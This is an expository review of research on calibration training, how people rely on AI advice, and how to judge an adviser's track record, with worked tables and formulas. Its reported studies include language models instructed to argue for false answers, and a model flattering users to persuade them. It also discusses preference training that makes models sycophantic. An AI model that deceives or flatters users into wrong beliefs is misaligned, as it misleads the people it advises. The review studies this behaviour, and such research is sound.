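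Before the course, the analysts gave ranges that were much too narrow. The course raised the share of ranges that contained the true population from roughly 38% to 74%. But the analysts were already underconfident about the true-or-false statements, and the course increased their underconfidence from roughly 10 points to 14. (These four figures are estimates calculated from the published averages and test statistics.) Accuracy on the statements was 80% before the course and 76% after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

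The course would have looked highly effective if Kelly and Mandel had tested only the ranges, and harmful if they had tested only the statements. They conclude that it mainly lowered the analysts' confidence, which helps overconfident people and harms underconfident ones. Similarly, they cite a 1987 study by Arkes and colleagues in which outcome feedback turned overconfidence into underconfidence.

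This result is unsurprising given the course content. Trainees hear several times that most people are overconfident, and they learn to start with extremely wide ranges. In the premortem, they are asked only for reasons they might be wrong, and the course has no comparable exercise on why they might be right.

Mandel and Barnes found that strategic forecasts from analysts' actual work were underconfident, so a course that lowers confidence could make such forecasts less useful to ministers. An employer should find out whether its staff are overconfident or underconfident before paying for training.

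Kelly and Mandel also found that analysts who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other (the correlation was −0.06 for the size of the error and −0.10 for its direction). They take this as further evidence that the course did not teach a general skill of judging one's own accuracy. Their argument is weakened by the fact that a general loss of confidence should also have produced a correlation. Analysts who became much more cautious about ranges should have become more cautious about statements too. The analysts may instead have learned two separate habits, or 20 questions of each kind may have been too few to reveal a correlation.

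Even after hours of training against overconfidence, the analysts seem to have given too much credit to their familiarity with a city. They tended to give slightly narrower ranges for cities they said they knew better, which is sensible if familiarity makes people more accurate. But those ranges were slightly less likely to contain the true population.

There was no untrained group, so some of the changes may have come from taking the test a second time. The second test also came too soon to show whether the improvement in ranges would last.

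### Less confidence or better judgement

The usual scores can't distinguish a general loss of confidence from a real improvement in judgement. Suppose, for example, that a person takes a test with equal numbers of history and geography questions and says she is 90% sure of every answer. She gets 90% of the history questions and 60% of the geography questions right, so her overall accuracy is 75% and she is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

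One course might teach her to say 75% for everything. Another might teach her to say 90% for history and 60% for geography. Either would reduce both her overconfidence and her expected calibration error on this test to zero. The courses differ in her Brier scores, and in what happens when she later takes a test with only history questions:

| | Brier score, both subjects | Brier score, history only | Error in confidence, history only |
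|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained: always says 90% | 0.210 | 0.090 | none |
| Says 75% for everything | 0.188 | 0.113 | 15 points too low |
| Says 90% for history, 60% for geography | 0.165 | 0.090 | none |

Saying 75% for everything helps on the mixed test but is a mistake on the history test. A good experiment therefore needs some questions on which people are underconfident and some on which they are overconfident. It also needs a measure of discrimination, an untrained comparison group, and a second test some months later.

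People can appear perfectly calibrated while giving useless ranges, because they can make the ranges as wide as they like. Someone asked for 90% ranges for the populations of 20 cities could say that 18 of them have between zero and ten billion inhabitants and that the other two have between one and two. Exactly 90% of her ranges would contain the true population, but she would have told nobody anything about any city. Researchers should therefore also check how wide the ranges are, and whether people give narrower ones where they know more.

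Few methods have improved discrimination. In 1992 Benson and Önkal gave some people forecasting football games feedback about their discrimination, but it didn't improve. Stone and Opel's lecture did improve discrimination, because it taught the students something about the pictures. An obvious next step would be to combine such teaching with feedback on calibration, so that people don't become overconfident as they learn.

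### Training the people who use AI

The same distinction affects what people do with AI advice. Suppose the person in the example consults an AI that is right on 80% of the questions in each subject and says so. If she goes with whoever is more confident, her score depends on her training:

| | AI right on 80%, says 80% | AI right on 70%, says 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained: keeps all her answers | 75% | 75% |
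| Says 75% for everything: always takes the AI's answer | 80% | 70% |
| Tells the subjects apart: takes the AI's answers in geography | 85% | 80% |

Lowering a person's confidence on every subject makes her follow the AI more. That helps if the AI is better than she is, but it also makes her easier to mislead if the AI overstates its confidence. Learning which subjects she knows well and which she doesn't helps in both cases.

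*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can learn to judge their own accuracy better and whether this changes how they use AI. First, 241 people predicted other people's incomes from short profiles, without any AI. One group had to consider which details pointed to the opposite answer and why their own answer might be wrong. Another could bet up to ten coins on each prediction. A third made 20 practice predictions, got feedback on each, and then saw a summary of how their confidence compared with their accuracy. The rest received no help.

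Considering the opposite and practising with feedback both reduced calibration error, while betting had no clear effect. Ma and colleagues suggest that the coins, worth only five cents for ten, may not have motivated people enough. The rules were also a problem, because people won the coins they staked if they were right and lost them if they were wrong, so anyone more than 50% sure would do best by staking all ten. The equivalent-bet test avoids this because the chance of winning on the wheel changes with the stated confidence.

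All three methods also improved people's accuracy, perhaps by making them think more carefully. People found considering the opposite more complicated and demanding, which limits its use for quick decisions. People without help rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the two groups whose calibration had improved did. This suggests that the people who most need such training may not ask for it.

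In a later experiment, Ma and colleagues gave practice with feedback to about half of 117 people before an AI advised them. The AI was right 75% of the time and stated its confidence. People who had practised were more likely to choose between their own answer and the AI's by which was held with more confidence. They rejected right advice less often than the others, followed wrong advice about as often, and gave more accurate final answers. When the AI's confidence was misleading, they made more errors than people without practice, as expected from the example.

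It's hard to credit these gains to better calibration. The practice also showed people the right answers to 20 income questions, and they were already right 78% of the time before they saw any advice. That alone would lower the study's measure of under-reliance, which counted every final answer that differed from right advice, because people who start with the right answer only have to keep it to match right advice. The practice made no significant difference on a stricter measure, accuracy in cases where the person and the AI had first disagreed. The experiment therefore shows that practice helped people predict incomes, but offers only weak evidence that it helped them use the AI.

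### People who overrate themselves

Some people reject good advice because they think too highly of their own answers. *Knowing About Knowing* studied this with 249 people who answered logic questions with help from an AI that was right two thirds of the time. After six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, those who had overestimated their score switched to the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 58% for those who had estimated it correctly.

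Overrating themselves may well lead people to ignore advice, but part of this link probably results from the comparison itself. Refusing good advice lowers a person's score, so the same self-estimate becomes an overestimate.

Some participants then went through a tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. Afterwards, they judged their own scores better. Among those who had misjudged their score at first, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 to 1.14 questions out of six. People who had overestimated themselves seemed to improve somewhat in accuracy and reliance, though not significantly by the study's own standard. Those who had underestimated themselves did much worse than before, with their accuracy falling from 73% to 55%.

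Chance could produce both changes even if the tutorial had no effect. Someone who would normally solve four of six questions will sometimes solve only two. If she estimates four, she counts as overestimating herself, but she will probably do better on the next six anyway. Someone who gets lucky in the first round and estimates four counts as underestimating herself, and will probably do worse in the next. In the fair comparison, between people randomly chosen to get the tutorial and people who weren't, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or on any measure of reliance.

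People who learn to judge their own unaided work may still misjudge the work they do with an AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 people solved LSAT-style problems. In the first experiment, people with access to a language model scored about three points higher than a comparison score for people without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. Weaker performers usually overestimate themselves most, but this pattern had weakened or disappeared. A course that picked out the weakest performers for help would therefore miss many people who needed it.

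An AI's confidence can also affect how confident its users are. Koch describes a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the AI's stated confidence and stayed there after the AI was gone. Feedback on each answer reduced this effect but did not remove it. Training people before they start using an AI may therefore not be enough, because using the AI can gradually undo the training.

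A course that makes competent people doubt themselves may also make them check the AI less. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers that Koch summarises, people who were more confident in their own abilities said they evaluated AI output more actively, while those who trusted the AI more said they put less effort into critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports and doesn't show causation.

### Learning where the AI fails

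A user who knows her own accuracy also needs to know the AI's accuracy to decide when to follow it. Suppose half the questions are about contracts and half are about tax. She is right on 70% of the questions on each topic, while the AI is right on 95% of those about contracts and 55% of those about tax. If she knows only that the AI is right 75% of the time overall, she will follow it on everything and score 75%. If she knows its accuracy on each topic, she will keep her own answers about tax and score 82.5%. More training in self-assessment couldn't give her the extra 7.5 points, because she already judges her own accuracy correctly.

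Some training has people practice with an AI's mistakes, often during onboarding, to teach them when to rely on it. *Knowing About Knowing* cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a brief lesson explained that a model may perform differently on different data. Afterwards, people relied less on the model in cases unlike its training data, where they had previously relied on it too much. Similarly, Cabrera and colleagues found that people used an AI better after learning which kinds of cases it tended to get wrong.

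People can also discover such patterns themselves if they get prompt feedback, as the trivia teams did. Explanations can help too if they show users how the AI's reasoning differs from their own. According to Koch, a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues found that these explanations improved people's judgement of their own knowledge and their decisions about when to delegate to an AI.

General courses on AI have a harder task because they can't cover every system's errors on every kind of question. There is little evidence that they work. All the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a course on AI, so the trial couldn't test whether the course helped. In the experiment on AI's weaknesses that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people's trust fell, but false statements influenced them as much as before. As with calibration training, people's general attitude was easier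 to change than their ability to spot a particular error.

People's knowledge of an AI's errors can also go out of date quickly. A doctor's weaknesses in diagnosis probably change slowly, but a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. If the old model was poor at tax and good at contracts, and the new one is the opposite, users who still expect the old pattern will override correct answers about tax and trust wrong answers about contracts.

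## Do people use a source's track record when they can see it?

An adviser's past answers can help someone judge whether its next one is right, but only if they can find out which past answers were right. People who need advice are often the least able to find this out. Plato raised this problem in a dialogue where Socrates asks whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

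### Choosing between two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its modern form in *Experts* (2001). A novice hears two experts contradict each other on a question she can't judge herself, as jurors do when each side in a trial calls its own specialist. Goldman asks whether she can have good reason to believe one more than the other. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials and ratings, the experts' interests, and their past successes.

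Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because they rest largely on what Goldman calls esoteric claims, which only specialists can check. The novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, since a well-coached witness can give them too.

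Counting experts works only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose the novice has no view on a claim, and an expert X, who is right 80% of the time, accepts it. The odds that it is true are then 4 to 1. If a second expert, Y, accepts it as well, she should multiply those odds by

P(Y accepts it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y accepts it, given that X does and it is false)

If Y is equally reliable and reached his view independently, this ratio is 0.8/0.2, and the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and his support adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as he does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong.

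In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees with Goldman that siding with the view that has more supporters is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's formal case depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt Goldman's case is that people choose whom to follow. If they choose well, a large following is some evidence in the leader's favour, even if the followers never check anything the leader says.

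Credentials have a similar weakness, since they ultimately show that other experts agreed with the candidate. A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader who knows who paid should give less weight to a favourable report funded by a company, although part of the difference may be because companies funded studies of better drugs.

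Goldman thinks that an expert's past successes may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can check some past answers even if they can't judge today's, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Likewise, someone who doesn't know how to repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair. If an expert keeps getting such things right when there are thousands of possible answers each time, luck is a poor explanation.

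Judging a source by its track record works best in fields such as weather forecasting, where forecasters and their audience can learn from the same results. It works less well in medicine, because a patient sees only her own recovery. She can't apply Goldman's test of a good repair, which is whether treated systems recover faster than untreated ones.

Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally check the track records of the experts they hear from. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look them up. As a partial solution, Goldman suggests that experts with proven records can train and assess others, so novices can extend some trust to people whose records they have never seen. But students may also learn their teacher's mistakes, which brings back the problem of counting experts as separate evidence when they aren't independent.

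### Five conversations with a chatbot

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from an adviser's record over a series of conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. In the first two experiments, participants got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

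Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. The adviser was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. In every group, it agreed with the participant's first answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how often people switched to its answer. Only some participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

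| Switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (123 students), feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (128 students), no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third (420 students), feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Fourth (263 adults online), AI adviser, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
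| Fourth, human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

(The figures for the third experiment leave out a group who received only a one-line hint.)

The third experiment is the most informative, because the researchers assigned feedback at random. It was also the hardest test for the AI, which always argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question, the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). With feedback, an AI that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 67% of people, while one that had been wrong in all four persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the AI that had been right persuaded 38% and the one that had been wrong persuaded 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

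In the first two experiments, people were unsure about the fifth question and were much easier to persuade. Even after learning that the AI had been wrong four times in a row, 61% accepted its answer. But Jones and colleagues estimate from people's low initial confidence that about 40% would have changed their answer by chance.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. It does seem to start high, since people in the fourth experiment switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time when it disagreed with them in the first conversation. But in the third experiment, people followed the always-right AI 67% of the time with feedback and 38% without, so seeing its successes apparently made them trust it more. Trust had more room to grow when people began with a firm answer of their own.

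The 67% also shows that a good record can mislead. All of these people gave up a right answer, but most of them were probably making a reasonable choice. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so the odds on such an answer were only about 55 to 45. Suppose someone who has seen the AI get four out of four right cautiously estimates its reliability at five in six. If its errors are independent of hers, its disagreement changes the odds on her answer to

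55/45 × (1/6)/(5/6) = 0.24

This gives her own answer a 20% chance of being right. In Fok and Weld's terms, she over-relied by the outcome standard but did well by the strategy standard. She had already learned from the feedback that two of her four earlier answers were wrong, though she had been confident in all four.

### Noticing errors without doubting the adviser

People without feedback could partly tell when the AI was wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet those who had often resisted the AI when it was wrong were no more sceptical of it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

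People's ratings of an AI sometimes reflected its record better than their reliance on it did. In the second experiment, participants without feedback said the always-right AI made mistakes less often than the other two did (3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0), but they followed all three equally. This is another reason to measure reliance instead of asking about trust.

People resisted false arguments mainly when they were already confident. Jones and colleagues compared conversations in which people could not have told from the AI's record whether it was right. They estimate that a true answer had an advantage over a false one of about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident, and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. People usually consult a chatbot when they are unsure, which is when they are less likely to resist a false argument.

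People also could not tell from a record of errors why the AI was wrong. After the first experiment, participants rated innocent mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations, although the researchers had instructed the model to defend false answers. The reason matters because someone who thinks an adviser is ignorant about physics may still trust it on other subjects, which would be unwise if it is trying to mislead her.

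### Other people as advisers

In the fourth experiment, some participants received advice from another participant instead of GPT-5. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser supported what people already believed. In the fifth conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, the averages work out at about 71% for the AI and 48% for the human.

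A good record raised the AI's success in that conversation from 55% to 90%, but made no significant difference for human advisers. This doesn't show that people ignore the records of human experts, because these advisers had no special knowledge and had to defend an answer that the researchers chose at random, which about half the time was not their own. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One wrote, for example, that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". People who hear a right answer defended with false statements have little reason to think the adviser is knowledgeable. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers' messages.

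The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, and the fourth used American adults but gave every group feedback. Nobody earned money for right answers, and every question had two options and a definite answer. Five short conversations also can't show what people learn about a chatbot over months, when they may discover some of its errors without an experimenter's feedback. The result that seems most likely to generalise is that a track record influences people much more when someone tells them whether each answer was right.

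### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Earlier experiments found that people could sometimes tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe one by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which people guessed the dates of historical events and saw an adviser's guesses. If an adviser dates the American constitution to 1450, anyone who roughly knows the date can tell that the adviser doesn't. People can learn much less about an adviser from a choice between two options, and a chatbot can give good-sounding reasons for a bad choice.

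In another experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung found that people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Agreement can be a sensible guide, but its value depends on how much the person knows. Suppose she is right on a share p of two-option questions, the adviser is right on a share r, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

share of agreement = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

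For each extra point of the adviser's accuracy, agreement rises by 2p − 1 points.

| She is right on | Agrees with an adviser who is right 90% of the time | Agrees with one who is right 60% of the time | Agrees with one who repeats her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 56% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 40% | 42% | 48% | 100% |

When a person knows a subject well, the better adviser agrees with her more often. If she is guessing, she can't judge an adviser by how often they agree. On questions where a common misconception makes her wrong more often than right, the worse adviser agrees with her more. Agreement is therefore a good test of an adviser mainly for people who already know the subject well and need little advice.

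The last column shows the danger of flattery. An adviser that always repeats her answer agrees with her more than any honest adviser could, but is never more accurate than she is. If users reward agreement, training a model on their preferences may make it more agreeable, so that users trust it more even though they learn less from it.

Shared errors have a similar effect. In the earlier table of an expert and an AI, the two agreed on 62 of 100 questions when their errors were independent and on 78 when they shared errors, though the AI was equally accurate in both cases. An expert who judged the AI by how often it agreed with her would prefer the version that shares her errors, even though she could learn more from the other one.

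Jones and colleagues deliberately made agreement useless as a cue to an adviser's reliability. Every adviser agreed with the participant on half of the first four questions, and the participant had been right on half of them. People judging a chatbot in daily life can use agreement as a cue, so they may learn more about its reliability than these participants did, or they may be misled by agreement, which these participants couldn't be.

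In the transcripts, the odds that the AI would persuade a participant who disagreed with it were about 2.5 times as high when it flattered them in its first message. The researchers adjusted for several features of the participant's opening message, such as its length and whether it expressed disagreement, but they didn't assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed open to persuasion. On comparable questions, GPT-4.5 used flattery in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%.

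### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

People can learn an adviser's track record from experience or from a written summary. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) compared the two. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its AI was a simple prediction model, very different from a chatbot, but it separates stated from observed accuracy unusually well.

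In the first experiment, 1,994 people made 40 predictions about whether a participant in a speed-dating event would want to see his or her date again. Each time, they answered, saw the model's prediction and could then revise their own. Some read beforehand that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large data set, while others read nothing about its accuracy. The model's predictions were the same for everyone. Halfway through, they saw how many of the first 20 they had got right and that the model had got 80% right.

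People followed the model more when its stated accuracy was higher. This effect shrank but did not disappear after they saw the model's results. A ten-cent bonus for each right answer made no detectable difference.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how well the model did on the first 20 predictions. Its stated accuracy still mattered afterwards if it had got them all right, but had at most a very small effect if it had got only 55% right. A third experiment confirmed that people trusted the model more after better results, whatever accuracy they had read about. They also seemed to compare the model with themselves, and trusted it more if it had beaten their own score, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

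With only 20 predictions, a model that gets 16 right could plausibly have a true accuracy between about 56% and 94%. The stated figures came from 500 cases, so if the new cases resembled the old ones, the stated figure should have 25 times the weight of the observed one. A stated 60% and an observed 80% would then combine to about 61%. But the new cases may differ from the old ones, and the user's own short record may be the first sign of that. It is therefore sensible for users to shift some weight to their own observations, by an amount that depends on how similar the cases are.

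In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) used the same dating task to test how people respond when they also see the model's confidence in each prediction. The model's confidence affected how likely people thought it was to be right, but did not reliably affect whether they followed it. Stated and observed accuracy affected both, and observed accuracy generally had the larger effect on whether people followed the model. The study supports the earlier finding about accuracy, although it isn't an exact replication. Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people may give too much weight to a few results they have seen themselves.

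### A running impression

People who see a source's record build up case by case form a changing impression of the source rather than keeping a tally, and that impression can affect their decisions more than it should. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), medical doctors diagnosed 30 written cases with help from a simulated AI. After each case, they learned the right diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

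Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Some of this difference may arise because some doctors trusted the AI more than others did, rather than because each doctor's trust changed during the session.

To the extent that trust rose and fell with recent results, the changes mostly reflected luck. For each case, the researchers had drawn a confidence level and then made the AI right with that probability. A run of errors therefore didn't make the next diagnosis any less reliable than its stated confidence, so two bad cases gave a doctor very little reason to start rejecting advice.

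Srinivasan and Thomason tried to correct for these swings. When a user's trust was low, the AI gave reasons for its recommendation. When trust was high, the AI gave reasons why the recommendation might be wrong. With both the doctors and lay people who answered science questions, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses also reduced over-reliance, but not under-reliance. These methods all require the system to know how much the user trusts it. The researchers couldn't estimate this accurately from people's behaviour alone, so in practice a chatbot would have to keep asking users how much they trust it.

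### Telling users where an AI is strong and weak

Users can't tell from a single accuracy figure which answers to doubt. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested a more detailed record, the AI's accuracy on cases like the one being judged. They asked 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and four groups saw the predictions of an AI that was right 80% of the time.

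One of those four groups saw only the AI's predictions. Another also learned its overall accuracy, which was 80%. A third saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and the fourth saw its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar individuals. To estimate accuracy for similar individuals, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to group people by how often the first model was right about them. This second model correctly predicted whether the first had made a mistake only 66% of the time.

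According to Behzad and colleagues, any information about the AI's performance improved people's decisions. Seeing the AI's confidence helped people tell when to follow it, as did seeing its accuracy on similar cases, which seemed slightly more helpful.

Two features of the design make it hard to predict how well such a display would work elsewhere. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could also discover the AI's weaknesses for themselves, which few users of real systems can do. The researchers also chose the AI's errors so that the extra information gave a useful warning for half of them and was misleading for the other half. The more accurate the model of the AI's mistakes, the larger the benefit would be.

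### Confident witnesses

A record can also change how people interpret an adviser's confidence. In 2007 the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues published two experiments in which people judged the credibility of witnesses. At first, people found confident witnesses more credible than hesitant ones. When they learned that a witness had been wrong about a detail, the witness lost more credibility if he or she had been confident about that detail, and a less confident witness could then seem more credible than a more confident one.

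Witnesses in these experiments who had made the same mistake lost different amounts of credibility, so people evidently considered more than the number of errors. They seem to have judged whether a witness's confidence matched her accuracy. A witness who was unsure about a detail she got wrong has shown that her doubts are informative, so her confidence about the rest of her testimony is better evidence too. This is a sensible inference about calibration, although a single error is a very small sample.

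The experiments suggest that people start with the confidence heuristic but give it up when they have evidence against it. For that to happen, someone has to expose the error, as an opposing lawyer does in court, and people have to remember what the witness claimed to be sure of. In later research, Tenney and other colleagues found that people who had expressed their overconfidence in words lost more of their reputation when their actual performance was revealed than people who had shown it only through their manner. A confident manner is harder to hold against someone who never claimed to be certain. The same may be true of a chatbot that writes in an assured tone but never states how confident it is.

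### Weighting experts by formula

Someone who has the track records of several experts can weight their judgments by those records instead of relying on impressions. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for calculating the weights from the records. Risk analysts have since used it for questions on which there is little data, such as the risks from volcanoes and nuclear accidents.

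Experts first answer about ten or more "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values across the questions. The analyst then calculates two scores.

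The calibration score compares the shares s that actually fell into the four parts with the expected shares p:

D = Σ s × ln(s / p)

For N questions, the score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × D. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

The information score rewards narrow ranges. If r is the share of a question's whole plausible scale that each of the four parts covers, the score for that question is

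Σ p × ln(p / r)

and the analyst averages it over the questions. It is zero for an expert who spreads her probability evenly over the whole scale.

Suppose three experts each answer ten seed questions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, with ranges centred on 500.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values below the range, in its lower half, in its upper half, above it | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 5, 4, 1 |
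| Width of each 90% range | 200 | 40 | 600 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.002 | 0.68 |
| Information score | 1.15 | 2.58 | 0.23 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.78 | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| Final weight | 84% | 0% | 16% |

B sounds the most precise, but only four of his ten ranges contain the true value. The method excludes experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, and B would get almost no weight even without the cut-off. A and C are equally well calibrated, but A gets five times as much weight because her ranges are much narrower.

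Now the analyst asks for the probability that a dam will overflow in the next ten years. A says 20%, B says 90% and C says 30%. Equal weights give 47%, and Cooke's weights give 22%. Someone who listened to all three and was impressed by B's precision might have settled on a figure above 47%.

The weights depend partly on luck, especially with so few questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so such an expert will score below 0.5 about half the time and below 0.1 about one time in ten. Two equally good experts can therefore easily receive very different weights. A simple average avoids this risk, so the comparison with equal weighting has to use questions that were not used to set the weights.

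Abigail Colson and Cooke made this comparison in 2017 using 33 studies done since 2006. Cooke's method did better than equal weighting in all but one study when they tested it on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights. They then repeatedly set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%. Cooke's method did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good.

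Forecasts were scored by multiplying calibration by information, the same product that sets the weights. On the new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts had only about three quarters of the calibration score of the equally weighted ones, but about twice the information score. Their advantage therefore came from narrower ranges, which outweighed their poorer calibration. Narrower ranges help someone who has to choose between options that look equally good under a vague forecast, and can justify some loss of calibration. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall might prefer the equal weights, since a flood outside her range would cost much more than a few extra metres of concrete.

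## What must a published track record contain to be worth trusting?

In Cooke's method, every expert answers the same questions, the analyst knows the answers, and nobody can withdraw an answer that turned out badly. Most published track records meet none of these conditions. Before relying on one, a reader needs to know how many answers it covers, how hard the questions were, who chose them, who decided which answers were right, and whether the source has changed since.

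### Enough answers, of similar difficulty

To tell apart two sources that are right on shares p₁ and p₂ of their questions, one needs roughly this many scored answers from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference between two equally good sources at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives 196 answers from each source if they are right 90% and 80% of the time, about 680 if they are right 90% and 85% of the time, and about 3,800 for 90% and 88%. Fewer are needed if both sources answer the same questions and get the same ones wrong. For the 90% and 80% sources, about 80 shared questions are enough if the better source is wrong only on questions the weaker one also gets wrong.

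Few professionals have records that long, and when errors are rare, the record needs to be even longer. *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice of Cardiac Surgeon* describes Pennsylvania's report cards, which score every heart surgeon with at least 30 bypass operations. Suppose 2% of patients die under a typical surgeon. A surgeon with twice that death rate still has a 29% chance of losing none of 30 patients. A typical surgeon has a 12% chance of losing two or more, which would make the recorded death rate at least 6.7%. Telling the two surgeons apart reliably would take about 480 operations. Pennsylvania reports only whether a surgeon's death rate was higher than expected, as expected or lower, which is more honest than a ranking to one decimal place.

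Length doesn't help if the sources answered different kinds of questions. In this example, each source has answered 100:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall | With equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 95% of 90 | 50% of 10 | 90% | 72% |
| Source B | 97% of 30 | 60% of 70 | 71% | 79% |

B is better on both kinds of question but looks 19 points worse overall because most of its questions were hard. The last column corrects for this by giving both sources the same mix of easy and hard questions. The correction needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the sources' own results, and it can still mislead if B's "hard" questions were harder than A's. The rates in this example are meant as true rates, as ten hard questions would be far too few to measure A's rate on them.

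### Who picks the claims and who settles them

A source can appear more accurate than it is by choosing which of its answers count. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 100 questions each and publishes the best result. If every version has a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the best will score about 87% by luck. The usual protection is to fix the list of questions before anyone knows the answers, and to retest the chosen version on new questions. The record should also state how many questions the source declined to answer. The intelligence analysts' excellent scores, for example, covered only the forecasts they chose to make.

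Vague claims are harder to deal with because they are so common. "Growth may slow sharply next year" could mean that growth will fall below 1%, or only that it will be lower than this year. It seems better to score only the claims with a clear test, and to publish the share of claims without one, than to give each reading a weight and average the results. With averaging, if growth falls from 3% to 2% and the stricter reading has a weight of 60%, the claim scores 0.4. A pundit who is usually wrong could then improve her score by being vague, since she would get partial credit almost whatever happened.

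Someone also has to decide what happened. Deaths are easy to establish, but it is often hard to tell whether a government kept a promise. A record should therefore show how much its score depends on disputed outcomes, as Mandel and Barnes did for the analysts' forecasts. Errors in the answer key also distort scores. If the key is wrong on 5% of a set of two-option questions, a source that gets every question right scores 95%, and a source that makes the same errors as the key can score higher.

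An AI system can change after someone has scored it but keep the same name, so a record has to identify the version and setup that produced it. This is a particular problem for forecasts about next year, because the model may have been retired by the time anyone can score them. Unlike a surgeon, though, an AI system can be retested in an afternoon. If the old version's accuracy is well established at 90%, testing the new one on about 85 questions gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 80%. The questions should be new, because the developer may have trained the new version on published ones.

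### Surgeons with public scores

The discussion so far has left out how sources react to being scored. Surgeons changed their behavior when they were scored, and the evidence for this goes back more than 30 years.

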